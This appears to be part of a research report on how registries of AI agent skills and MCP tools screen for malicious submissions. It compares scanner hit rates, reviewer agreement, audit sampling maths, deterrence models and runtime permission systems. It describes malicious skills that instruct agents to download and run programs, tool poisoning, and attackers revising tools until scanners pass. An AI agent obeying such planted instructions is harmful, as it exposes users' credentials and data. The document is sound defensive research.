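| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub's automated verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | "Do not install" advice from one scanner, SkillSpector | 45.8% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in what people count. On ClawHub, "suspicious" means that a user should review the skill before trusting it. Koc and colleagues give the example of a remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which ClawHub marked as suspicious because it didn't properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands. "Malicious" also has more than one meaning. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools, which may harm other people but not the person who installs them.

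Timing also affected Koi's results, because Koi looked at a small, new registry while a few accounts were flooding it with copies of the same attack. The strictest counts, by contrast, are best read as minimums, because they leave out anything that the initial screening missed or that did nothing harmful while researchers were watching.

The way researchers combine results can also inflate a rate. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied skills on the registry Skills.sh. At least one scanner had flagged 19.29% of the skills, but 45.89% of the repositories that held them contained at least one flagged skill, because a repository with many skills has more chances to be flagged.

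To find out how many flags were justified, the researchers took 2,887 cases that both a language model and a Cisco scanner had flagged. A language model then compared the skill in each case with the project around it, and only 15 of the flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This figure probably understates how many flags were justified, because the final test looked for suspicious projects and could miss a harmful skill inside a respectable-looking one. An attacker can also write a README that matches the skill. Two people checked 18 of the projects and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the projects could still be harmful.

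The evidence suggests that skills designed to attack the people who install them usually make up a small share of a registry, quite possibly below 1%, though the share surges during attack campaigns. Rates of 40% or more measure how many skills could do damage or are poorly explained.

### Scanners that flag different skills

By June, three scanners (VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and a language model) had covered 61,990 of ClawHub's listings. They disagreed on 23,702 of these, which one or two of them flagged. All three flagged only 446.

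Koc and colleagues found a similar pattern in a snapshot from 31 May, with NVIDIA's SkillSpector in place of ClawHub's language model. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

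Some of this disagreement arises because the scanners flagged very different numbers of skills. In the May snapshot, SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal flagged 5,225, so more than 27,000 would have had a SkillSpector flag and no VirusTotal flag even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. It flagged 63% of those skills, compared with 49% of skills overall, which is only a modest sign that the two scanners were responding to the same thing.

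VirusTotal checks files and web addresses for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive powers and risky instructions. Of the 206 skills classed as malicious in ClawHub's final verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of those classed as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. These figures don't show which scanner was right, because the language model that reached the final verdict was given both scanners' results.

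Because scanners disagree in this way, a registry can't treat a second scanner as another check for the same problem. Blocking whatever any scanner flags would block half the catalogue, while blocking only what all of them flag would let nearly everything through, including malware that only an antivirus product would recognise.

### Testing scanners against human judgement

To measure accuracy, somebody has to decide which skills deserved a flag. Human reviewers did this for a sample drawn from a pool of 276 ClawHub listings, and weighting the results to represent the whole pool gives these rates:

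| Scanner on ClawHub | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.7% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 4.6% |

Reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the cases that no scanner had. These rates apply to that pool, not to the registry. A "flag" covered anything reviewers thought needed further attention, a much broader category than malice. This makes the test harsh for VirusTotal, which wasn't designed to detect skills that request too much access.

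Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on an easier task, telling deliberately malicious skills from harmless ones. They used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections and left out borderline cases. Three of the scanners shown here can use a language model, and the researchers tried several models.

| Scanner | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
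| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

Language models helped scanners a great deal, because fixed rules can't recognise a harmful request in ordinary English. The best overall result came from skill-vetter, a set of written instructions that a coding agent follows to inspect a skill. No registry in the study used it. Its hit rate was higher and its false alarm rate lower than those of people who approved agent actions with the most informative display, but the two tests used completely different material.

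A scanner's detection rate on one collection was a poor predictor of its rate on another. Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard, using the model DeepSeek-V4, caught 96.8% of the malicious skills in an artificial collection but 9.5% of those in a collection from real registries. VirusTotal did better on real attacks. It caught 87.9% of the 703 that Guo and colleagues had gathered but 21.6% of their full set of 3,944, most of which they had generated to cover many types of attack. Most of the real attacks delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, but it caught only 9.1% of the real attacks that stole credentials by other means.

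VirusTotal also raised only four false alarms on 4,000 harmless skills in that test. Its false alarm rate on harmless skills in general is probably higher, because the researchers chose popular skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

Yang and colleagues traced the scanners' errors and found that 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key, which is the normal way to log in. In 64% to 90% of the attacks they missed, depending on the scanner, scanners that used language models had identified the harmful part but then rated it as minor or discarded it. For example, skill-vetter often let malicious instructions through because the skill contained no program, even though the instructions were to download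 and run one.

A person who read those findings could have overruled the verdict. But the OpenStack and Qt reviews showed that people can also notice a problem without acting on it.

Better instructions fixed some of these errors. After the researchers added guidance to skill-vetter, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 on 150 harmless skills fell from an average of 66 to 9, and its misses on 150 malicious ones fell from 11 to 6. On a collection not used to design the guidance, the improved version still missed about 32 of 154 malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 114 with Qwen3.6. Stronger models may miss fewer, but a registry can't assume that a scanner's published hit rate will hold for new attacks.

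Scanners also don't always reach the same verdict on the same skill. When Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57.4% of the skills in one real-world collection, and AI-Infra-Guard did so on 64.3%. Most scanners were more consistent on artificial skills. An attacker whose skill is rejected could resubmit it, as researchers did successfully with Amazon's voice-app reviewers.

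### How far human reviewers agree

None of these tests measured how often a person would be wrong. For skills from real registries, they mostly treated human judgement as the correct answer. One way to measure human error is to have a second group of experts review the first group's decisions, as Yang and colleagues did for two collections of real skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. They confirmed that 95 of 157 skills in one collection and 148 of 193 in the other were malicious, or 69% overall. They reclassified 53 of the rest as harmless and 54 as risky or suspicious.

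This overstates how often experts disagree about the same question, because the second group required evidence that the author meant to harm the user. A skill that is dangerous only because its author was careless could meet the first group's standard but not the second's. A registry's reviewers would face the same problem unless the registry told them which standard to apply.

*SkillPrivus* (2026) offers a more direct measure, though it concerns privacy, not malice. Three people judged whether skills used personal data appropriately, and pairs of them agreed 83.4% of the time on average. Most uses were appropriate, so people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and it averaged 0.478 here. That implies they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance.

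Reviewers agree much more often when the evidence is clear. Two reviewers independently examined 300 of the attacks that Guo and colleagues had generated and agreed on every one. But they had records of what each skill did when it ran, and the sample included only skills that an automated test had already flagged as malicious. Someone who reads an unknown skill in a registry has neither the records nor the test result.

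Pandey and colleagues had people read every file in 140 listings that their system had called harmless, to check for missed threats. The readers had suspicions, at least two of them plausible at first, but the lead reviewer examined the code and upheld none. That result is reassuring, but a sample of 140 still allows for up to about 2.1% of harmless verdicts to be wrong. Across all 5,971 listings with that verdict, that would be about 125 missed threats, compared with 338 that the system flagged. At that rate, the system would have missed more than a quarter of all threats.

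### Replacing readers or ordering their queue

At the prices Yang and colleagues list, scanning a skill using skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 costs about a tenth of a cent, so a registry as large as ClawHub was in June could scan its whole catalogue for less than $80. It would make little sense to have people do the first reading of every submission when scanners can do it. Scanners can also block known malware without waiting for human approval, as antivirus software does.

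Scanners aren't accurate or consistent enough to make the remaining decisions alone. The best scanner has a false alarm rate of 6.3%, so it would block about 4,000 harmless skills in a catalogue of 65,000, and their developers would reasonably want a person to hear their appeals. It would let through a smaller number of harmful skills, but these could do more damage.

*MalSkills* shows how scanners can help human reviewers by narrowing down what they read. Its scanner selected 620 of 150,108 skills, and people confirmed that 400 of the 620 were malicious. A reviewer picking at random from the full set would have come across one of those 400 in about every 375 skills, compared with nearly two in three among the skills the scanner selected. The experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers would notice attacks more easily at the higher rate, and they would also have time to read each skill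 properly.

Reviewers may never read a malicious skill that the scanner ranks as low risk. omnicogg got through because software skipped the file that a person would have found most alarming. A registry could send any skill with an unreadable or oversized file to a reviewer instead of treating the unscanned file as safe. It would also need people to read some of the skills that scanners had cleared, or it would learn what scanners miss only from victims or outside researchers.

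Reviewers would need to see the scanner's evidence as well as its score, because many of the attacks it missed were visible in findings it had discounted. But they should read the skill first, so that the scanner's report doesn't narrow what they look for, as GPT-4's reviews did for programmers.

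## Calculating what review can achieve across a whole registry

A registry that uses both scanners and human reviewers still has to decide how many listings people should read, which ones, and how often. Simple arithmetic can compare the options, although several of its inputs are guesses. In the calculations below, an audit is a close reading of one listing by a person, and the inputs have these values unless stated otherwise:

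| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New listings per day | 349 | Measured: ClawHub's net growth from March to June 2026 |
| Reading time per listing | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| Hit rate (*h*) | 50% | Assumed. People approving agent actions reached 45% to 76% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | Assumed. The same people ranged from 8% to 14% |
| Base rate of harmful listings | 0.3% | Assumed, from the lower estimates for skill registries |
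| Share of listings audited (*f*) | 5% | Assumed |

The hit rate is the least certain of these. Nobody has measured it for manifests in ordinary use, and it probably varies greatly between obvious and well-disguised attacks.

### Reading every submission

The growth figure comes from Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, whose two counts of ClawHub were 91 days apart:

(65,175 − 33,399) listings ÷ 91.11 days ≈ 349 listings per day

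349 listings × 0.5 hours ≈ 175 reviewer-hours per day

If each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, that is about 35 full-time people. Reading the 65,175 listings already in the catalogue would take another 18 person-years. Apple has hundreds of people doing this kind of work, so a large company could afford it, but a volunteer project probably couldn't.

Daily growth varied widely around the average. Of the listings still visible in June, 26,229 dated from March, or about 846 a day, which would take 423 hours a day to read. Between 22 June and 14 July, net growth fell to about 133 listings a day, or 66 hours of reading. A team hired for the average would have fallen far behind in March. Net growth also excludes submissions that were later removed and new versions of existing skills, which also need reading. About 41% of the June listings had more than one version.

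Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that the official MCP registry gained about 195 servers a day in July and August 2026. At thirty minutes per server, reading one day's additions would take about 97 hours. Thirty minutes may be too short for a server. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers of the kind that run on the user's own computer. The 195 that worked had an average of 14 tools each, and one had 300. For a server with 14 tools, a reviewer would have about two minutes per tool.

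Software could shorten this queue before human review begins. Of Afsar's 400 servers, 150 failed to start for reasons other than missing credentials. A registry could require that a server start before assigning a reviewer, although some of the 150 might have started on a second attempt. Grouping copies would save less time, because Afsar found no near-identical tool descriptions by different authors.

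Reviewing every new listing would catch few harmful ones for the time spent. At a base rate of 0.3%, about one new ClawHub listing a day would be harmful. Reviewers would catch one every two days, reject about 35 harmless listings every day, and spend 333 hours reading for each harmful listing they caught. If a scanner first narrowed the queue until two thirds of the listings in it were harmful, as the one in *MalSkills* did, the reading time per harmful listing caught would fall to about an hour and a half.

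### Random sampling

A cheaper plan is to audit a random 5% of new listings, which takes about nine hours a day. A single harmful listing then has a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer and a 50% chance of being recognised if it does, so the registry catches it 2.5% of the time. If an attacker publishes *k* listings, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *h*)^*k*

This formula assumes that every listing is equally likely to be audited and that missing one listing doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss another. The second assumption is doubtful for copies of the same attack, since a reviewer who misses a trick the first time may also miss it the tenth. In the extreme case, reviewers either always recognise the attack or never do, with an even chance of each, and the formula becomes *h* × [1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*].

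| Attacker's listings | Chance of catching at least one, if misses are independent | The same, if reviewers always or never recognise the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% |

Sampling therefore works fairly well against mass campaigns like ClawHavoc but hardly at all against a single tool aimed at one company. Repeating the sample helps only slowly. Auditing a fresh 5% of the whole catalogue every month would give the registry a 26% chance of catching a given harmful listing within a year, again assuming independent misses. The audits would take about 1,600 hours a month, and the tool could do its damage in the meantime.

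If a campaign had 100 malicious listings, reviewers would catch two or three on average, and the rest would stay in the catalogue unless the registry could link them to the ones it had caught. Two accounts published most of the malicious ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues recovered, so removing everything by a caught publisher would have stopped much of that attack. An attacker can avoid this by using more accounts, and the registry would then need software to find listings that share text, code or download addresses.

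For a single listing, only the product of *f* and *h* matters. A registry with a fixed number of hours should therefore read twice as many listings in half the time each, as long as the hit rate falls by less than half. A registry could find the best reading time by testing its reviewers at different speeds.

### Choosing what to audit

Auditing popular tools first protects more users per hour of reading. Xiong and Zhang found that the most downloaded 1% of ClawHub skills accounted for 21% of downloads. Reading those 652 skills would take 326 hours. If harmful skills were as common among them as elsewhere and reviewers caught half, the ones they caught would account for about 11% of all downloads of harmful skills, compared with 0.5% for a random audit of the same size.

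This plan doesn't protect a tool's early users, because a new tool has no downloads to rank and nobody reads it until it becomes popular. An attacker who wants one company's customer list needs only one installation, and can avoid an audit by keeping the tool unpopular.

A registry could instead audit the listings that scanners flag as most dangerous. The share of harmful listings it catches then equals the share that reaches a reviewer multiplied by the reviewer's hit rate. The table compares three ways of choosing which 5% of new listings to audit, using the scanners' published hit and false alarm rates and assuming that reviewers read a random selection of the flagged listings.

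| How the registry chooses | Harmful listings that reach a reviewer | Harmful listings caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 2.5% |
| From those flagged by ClawHub's language-model scanner | 16% | 8% |
| From those flagged by skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 71% | 35% |

All three plans take nine hours of human reading a day, so a good scanner can make each hour far more productive. But the two scanners' rates come from different tests, and the 35% is optimistic because scanners often do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. An attacker can also run a public scanner and revise a tool until it passes, and reviewers who read only flagged listings will never see that tool.

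Spending some of the budget on random audits removes this certainty, but it won't catch many attacks. If a fifth of the audits were random, an attack that evaded the scanner would have a 0.5% chance of being caught. Random audits would also be slow to reveal what the scanner misses. They would cover about 1,270 listings a year, and even if they found nothing, a catalogue of 65,000 could still contain hundreds of missed attacks.

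Some registries might prefer to rank listings by the publisher's reputation. *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for packages in the programming language Rust. The system gives a penalty score to each assumption a user might make, such as "a package with many downloads is safe", and finds the set of assumptions with the lowest total penalty that would justify trusting the package. A higher total means a riskier package.

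To test the system, the researchers simulated typosquatting, in which an attacker hopes that people will confuse a malicious package with a popular one. They copied the code of the 100 most downloaded Rust packages and changed the names and authors. The system rated most of the copies critical but 25 safe, probably because the code in those 25 had no effects outside the program and depended only on packages the system considered safe. A real attacker would have to add harmful code, which might lead the system to rate the package as riskier, so 25% isn't a miss rate for actual attacks. But the test shows that a suspicious author may have little effect on the rating when everything else looks good.

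### Adding a second reader

If two reviewers each catch 50% of harmful listings and their misses are independent, at least one of them catches 75%. If reviewers tend to miss the same attacks, the gain is smaller. Let *m* be each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* the correlation between their misses:

combined hit rate = 1 − [*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)]

With *m* = 50% and *ρ* = 0.5, the combined hit rate is 62.5%. If either reviewer can reject a listing, the false alarm rate also rises, from 10% to between 14.5% and 19%.

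The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for people reading manifests. For comparison, Xiong and Zhang's results imply that ClawHub's three scanners together flagged about 65% of the listings that human reviewers would have flagged. If the scanners had the same individual hit rates but their misses were independent, they would have flagged 77%. People may share more or fewer blind spots than three programs designed for different purposes.

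Records from real projects give little support for adding reviewers. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* covered 159,254 code reviews in the Chromium browser project and found that files reviewed by more developers were more likely to have vulnerabilities. Extra reviewers are unlikely to cause vulnerabilities, so difficult files may attract more reviewers. But if extra reviewers helped a lot, they should have offset some of that effect. Di Biase and colleagues do cite older research in which the number of reviewers was among the most important influences on how well formal inspections worked. Reviewers in those inspections had assigned roles and followed a fixed procedure, which may have kept them from relying on each other.

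A second reader also uses time that could go to an unread listing. With 17 hours of review a day, a registry can read 10% of new listings once and catch 5% of the harmful ones, or read 5% of new listings twice and catch between 3.1% and 3.75% of the harmful ones. Second readings make sense once every listing has been read once, or for listings that a scanner flags as especially dangerous. A listing should get a second reading before another gets its first only if it is at least twice as likely to be harmful, or four times as likely when the correlation is 0.5.

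Giving the second reviewer a different job might reduce the correlation. One reviewer could read the manifest while the other runs the tool and watches what it sends. Someone who finds the wording harmless may still notice an unexplained network connection.

### Whether audits deter attackers

So far, the calculations treat the number of attacks as fixed. In an inspection game, a model from game theory, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who will break the rules if it pays. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyse a version with imperfect inspections. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the attack succeeds and loses *L* if the registry catches it. Attacking doesn't pay if:

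*f* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *f* × *h*) × *G*

If the registry audits 5% of listings (*f*) and reviewers catch 50% of the attacks they examine (*h*), deterring an attacker requires a loss more than 39 times the gain. Even if the registry audits every listing, the loss must exceed the gain, because reviewers miss half of the attacks. An anonymous attacker who loses only a free account has almost nothing at stake, so no realistic amount of auditing will deter that person.

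Mass campaigns are easier to deter. If the registry catches a campaign of 100 listings 92% of the time and can link and remove all of them before the attacker profits, a loss to the attacker of 9% of the campaign's total gain is enough to deter it. The registry can raise the loss by verifying identities, requiring a deposit or banning linked accounts. It can lower the gain by limiting how many people can install a new publisher's tools at first, or what those tools can access.

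*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* applies similar reasoning to a much more serious threat. It concludes that ports would probably have to inspect every container unless the defender could credibly threaten severe retaliation. An attacker who uses a malicious tool against a specific target also needs to succeed only once.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) show in *Inspection games* that inspectors can do better by announcing their plan and committing to it, which they call leadership. A registry could publish its audit rate but keep secret which submissions it will audit. It should also avoid a monthly quota that can run out. In one game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the rule-breaker can count the inspector's visits and wait until few or none remain. Auditing each submission with a fixed probability avoids this, though the workload then varies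 from month to month.

These models assume that attackers know the audit rate and respond rationally to it. Some attackers will misjudge or ignore the risk, so the 39-fold figure shows roughly how weak the incentive is but can't be used to predict how attackers will behave.

### Rechecking tools that change

An audit applies only to the version that somebody read. One way to prioritize repeat audits is to start with the tools that have changed most often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this plan on 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. He ranked servers by how often they changed in the first 44 or 60 days, selected the top 5%, and checked how many of the servers whose descriptions later changed were in that group.

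The selection included about 20% of the servers already in the registry at the time of the ranking whose descriptions later changed, four times as many as a random 5% would include. About half of all the servers with changed descriptions joined after the ranking, so the selection included only about 10% of the total. Past changes helped to predict later ones, but only 5% of servers had any earlier change, so there was no basis for ranking the others.

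Content binding avoids the need for prediction, because any change to the approved text prompts a new check. In the last 30 days of Bharti's data, this would have triggered about 38.7 rechecks a day. Rereading all of the roughly 19,000 descriptions would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly. Bharti recommends combining content binding with a periodic sweep, which would also cover new arrivals.

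These numbers may not apply to tool poisoning. Bharti studied the short text (at most 100 characters) in each server's registry listing. He did not observe the tool descriptions a server sends to the agent's model, which are much longer and may change more or less often. His 20% also counts servers selected for a new audit, whether or not the audit would have found a problem. Bharti runs a commercial scanner and so has an interest in the subject, but he released the registry data and the code behind his main results.

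Of his scanner's 18,543 verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of those verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had scanned an old copy of the registry. Content binding works only if the stored hash was computed from the exact text that the reviewer read or the scanner processed.

A registry can't protect users from changed descriptions by itself, because a server sends its descriptions directly to the client. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all clients automatically enable tools that a server adds later. A client could store hashes of the approved descriptions and block new text until someone accepts it. This would add prompts for legitimate updates, which users might soon approve by habit. Showing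 only the changed words would make the prompts quicker to check.

The hash also has to cover the package that users download, because its files can differ from those in the source repository. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) examined recent updates of the most downloaded packages in four software registries. In 20.1% of the updates, the published package contained at least one file that the study could not trace to the project's source repository. Many of these files are probably harmless build output, but the XZ and flatmap-stream attackers put malicious code only in the published files.

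Some changes to a tool don't alter any available file. According to Afsar, half of the servers in the official registry were available only remotely in August 2026, so an outsider couldn't compute a hash of their programs. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 59 tools for 11 weeks. Seven began to give different responses, even though the researchers had fixed each tool's version. Their system, ProbeID, records a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the tool is approved. Later it sends a secret selection of the same inputs and compares the responses.

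In an experiment with an agent, this check reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9. But two altered tools always passed, because none of the test inputs triggered the changed behaviour. The method also can't detect a tool that gives the usual answers while secretly copying the user's data. It requires repeated calls to each tool and a trustworthy first recording.

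### Sharing audits between organisations

If 100 companies use the same tool, each can spend half an hour reading it, or one can read it and tell the others. Rust developers can share reviews this way with a system called cargo vet. Each project that uses it keeps a list of audited packages and versions. Mozilla's *How it Works* explains that the software blocks new outside code unless a trusted organisation has audited it, and helps the developer find audits by others.

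Most of the reduction in reading comes from reusing earlier audits. If someone has audited a previous version, the developer only has to read what changed. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, importing another organisation's audits cuts the reading from 2,033 lines to 17. Google offered its audits to other projects in *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023), but advised them to consider whether an audit's criteria met their needs.

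Those criteria can be limited. Under ChromeOS's *cargo-vet* instructions, developers look for "locally obvious" malicious code, and a person with some knowledge of Rust is expected to skim 1,000 lines in under five minutes. That pace is more than 20 times the usual recommended limit of 500 lines an hour. A skim can still catch crude attacks, but another company might mistake it for a thorough inspection.

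Sharing also makes everyone dependent on one reader. If that person has a 50% chance of catching a harmful tool, there is a 50% chance that all 100 companies accept it. If each company read the tool separately, it would be much more likely that at least one noticed the harm and warned the rest. Cargo vet limits how far trust can spread. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that a project that imports another organisation's audits doesn't also import the audits that organisation trusts. ChromeOS goes further and does not automatically accept audits from outside Google.

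Large organisations still have gaps in their audits. When a project starts using cargo vet, its existing dependencies are exempt. A copy of Mozilla's configuration file for Firefox lists more than 100 packages with exemptions, even though it imports five sets of audits. Exemptions make it practical to start using the tool, but some may remain for years. An organisation can also record that a package failed an audit, and in Google's operating system Fuchsia, such a record overrides any exemption. For agent tools, a shared list of rejected versions may be as useful as a list of approved ones.

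Cargo vet is evidence that organisations can share audits, but not that the audits catch attacks. For agent tools, sharing audits would help most with popular tools that users run on their own computers. It would do little for the thousands of tools that hardly anyone uses, or for remote servers whose code outsiders can't read.

### Planting test manifests

A registry can replace the assumed hit rate of 50% with a measured one by adding its own harmful test manifests to the review queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. If test items made up 2% of the queue, a reviewer who reads 3,600 listings a year would see 72 of them. If she caught half, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a very weak reviewer but too large to rank good ones. A team of 35 would see about 210 test items a month, so at the same hit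 rate, the margin for the team as a whole would be about seven points.

Reading the tests would take the team a combined total of only 3.5 hours a day, but writing them is harder. The registry would need about 2,500 a year if each were used only once, and reviewers might learn to recognise them by their style. Test writers could base them on real attacks or generate variations with a language model, as Guo and colleagues did for most of their collection of malicious skills. The tests should also include subtle attacks in realistic proportions, since a team could score well on requests for private keys and still miss most disguised attacks.

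Planted items would also raise the number of harmful listings a reviewer sees in a year, from about 11 at a base rate of 0.3% to more than 80. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this would make her more willing to reject listings, both harmful and harmless. The registry should therefore also measure false alarms by having other people re-examine some of the rejected listings.

The registry would have to keep test items from reaching users when reviewers approve them. It should also tell reviewers that tests will occur, but not when. This might make them more careful, but if the tests are permanent, the extra care is a benefit rather than a distortion.

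### Enforcing permissions while tools run

Enforced permissions limit what a tool can do even if a reviewer misses something. On a phone, an app can't use the camera unless the operating system allows it, whatever the app's description says. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that MCP has no such central system. Each server's developer writes its access rules, and some servers don't check access at all. A malicious developer has no reason to write effective rules, so the protection has to come from software outside the tool.

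*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a system in which a skill must declare its permissions, the user or system grants them, and the software checks every attempt to use a file, command or other resource against what was granted. Skills probably have a lot of unnecessary access that could be removed. *SkillScope* (2026) studied 95 skills with excessive privileges and, before restricting them, observed 279 actions that went beyond what the skills needed.

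A more detailed system can also consider what has already happened in a task. For example, the rules in *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) might let a weather tool use the network, but not after the agent has read sensitive files. The system classified all of the paper's 20 test scenarios correctly, and did substantially worse without the rules about combinations of actions. With so few scenarios, a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

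Ravindran and Deochake also used their system to vet 16 tools before use. Eight were malicious copies with the same descriptions as the harmless originals, so a person who read only the descriptions couldn't have told them apart. The system monitored what the tools did when they ran, and rejected six of the eight malicious copies and none of the originals. When it also analysed the source code, it found more dangerous behaviour but rejected more of the harmless tools that had powerful abilities.

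Checking permissions takes little computing time. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compared several designs on a task that took 2.3 milliseconds without any checks. Most of the designs added less than a third of a millisecond and the slowest added about seven or eight milliseconds, delays that users wouldn't notice.

Deciding what to permit takes more work, because a simple ban on network access or commands would break many skills. Somebody has to choose narrower limits, such as one folder or one web address, and people often choose badly when they write broad rules in advance. A registry reviewer could set default limits for each tool, which would turn part of the audit into a lasting restriction.

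For a single targeted tool, suppose enforced permissions block 60% of the attacks that get past review (an invented figure). With random audits of 5% of listings, 39% of such attacks would succeed. Doubling the audits would reduce that only to 38%, but if permissions blocked 80% instead, it would fall to about 20%.

Permissions can't stop a tool from doing harm with the access they allow. A mail tool has to be able to send mail, so a general permission to send won't prevent it from sending a message to the wrong person. A remote server may receive a user's data for a legitimate purpose and then sell it. The user's software can restrict what it sends to the server, but not what the server does with the data afterwards.
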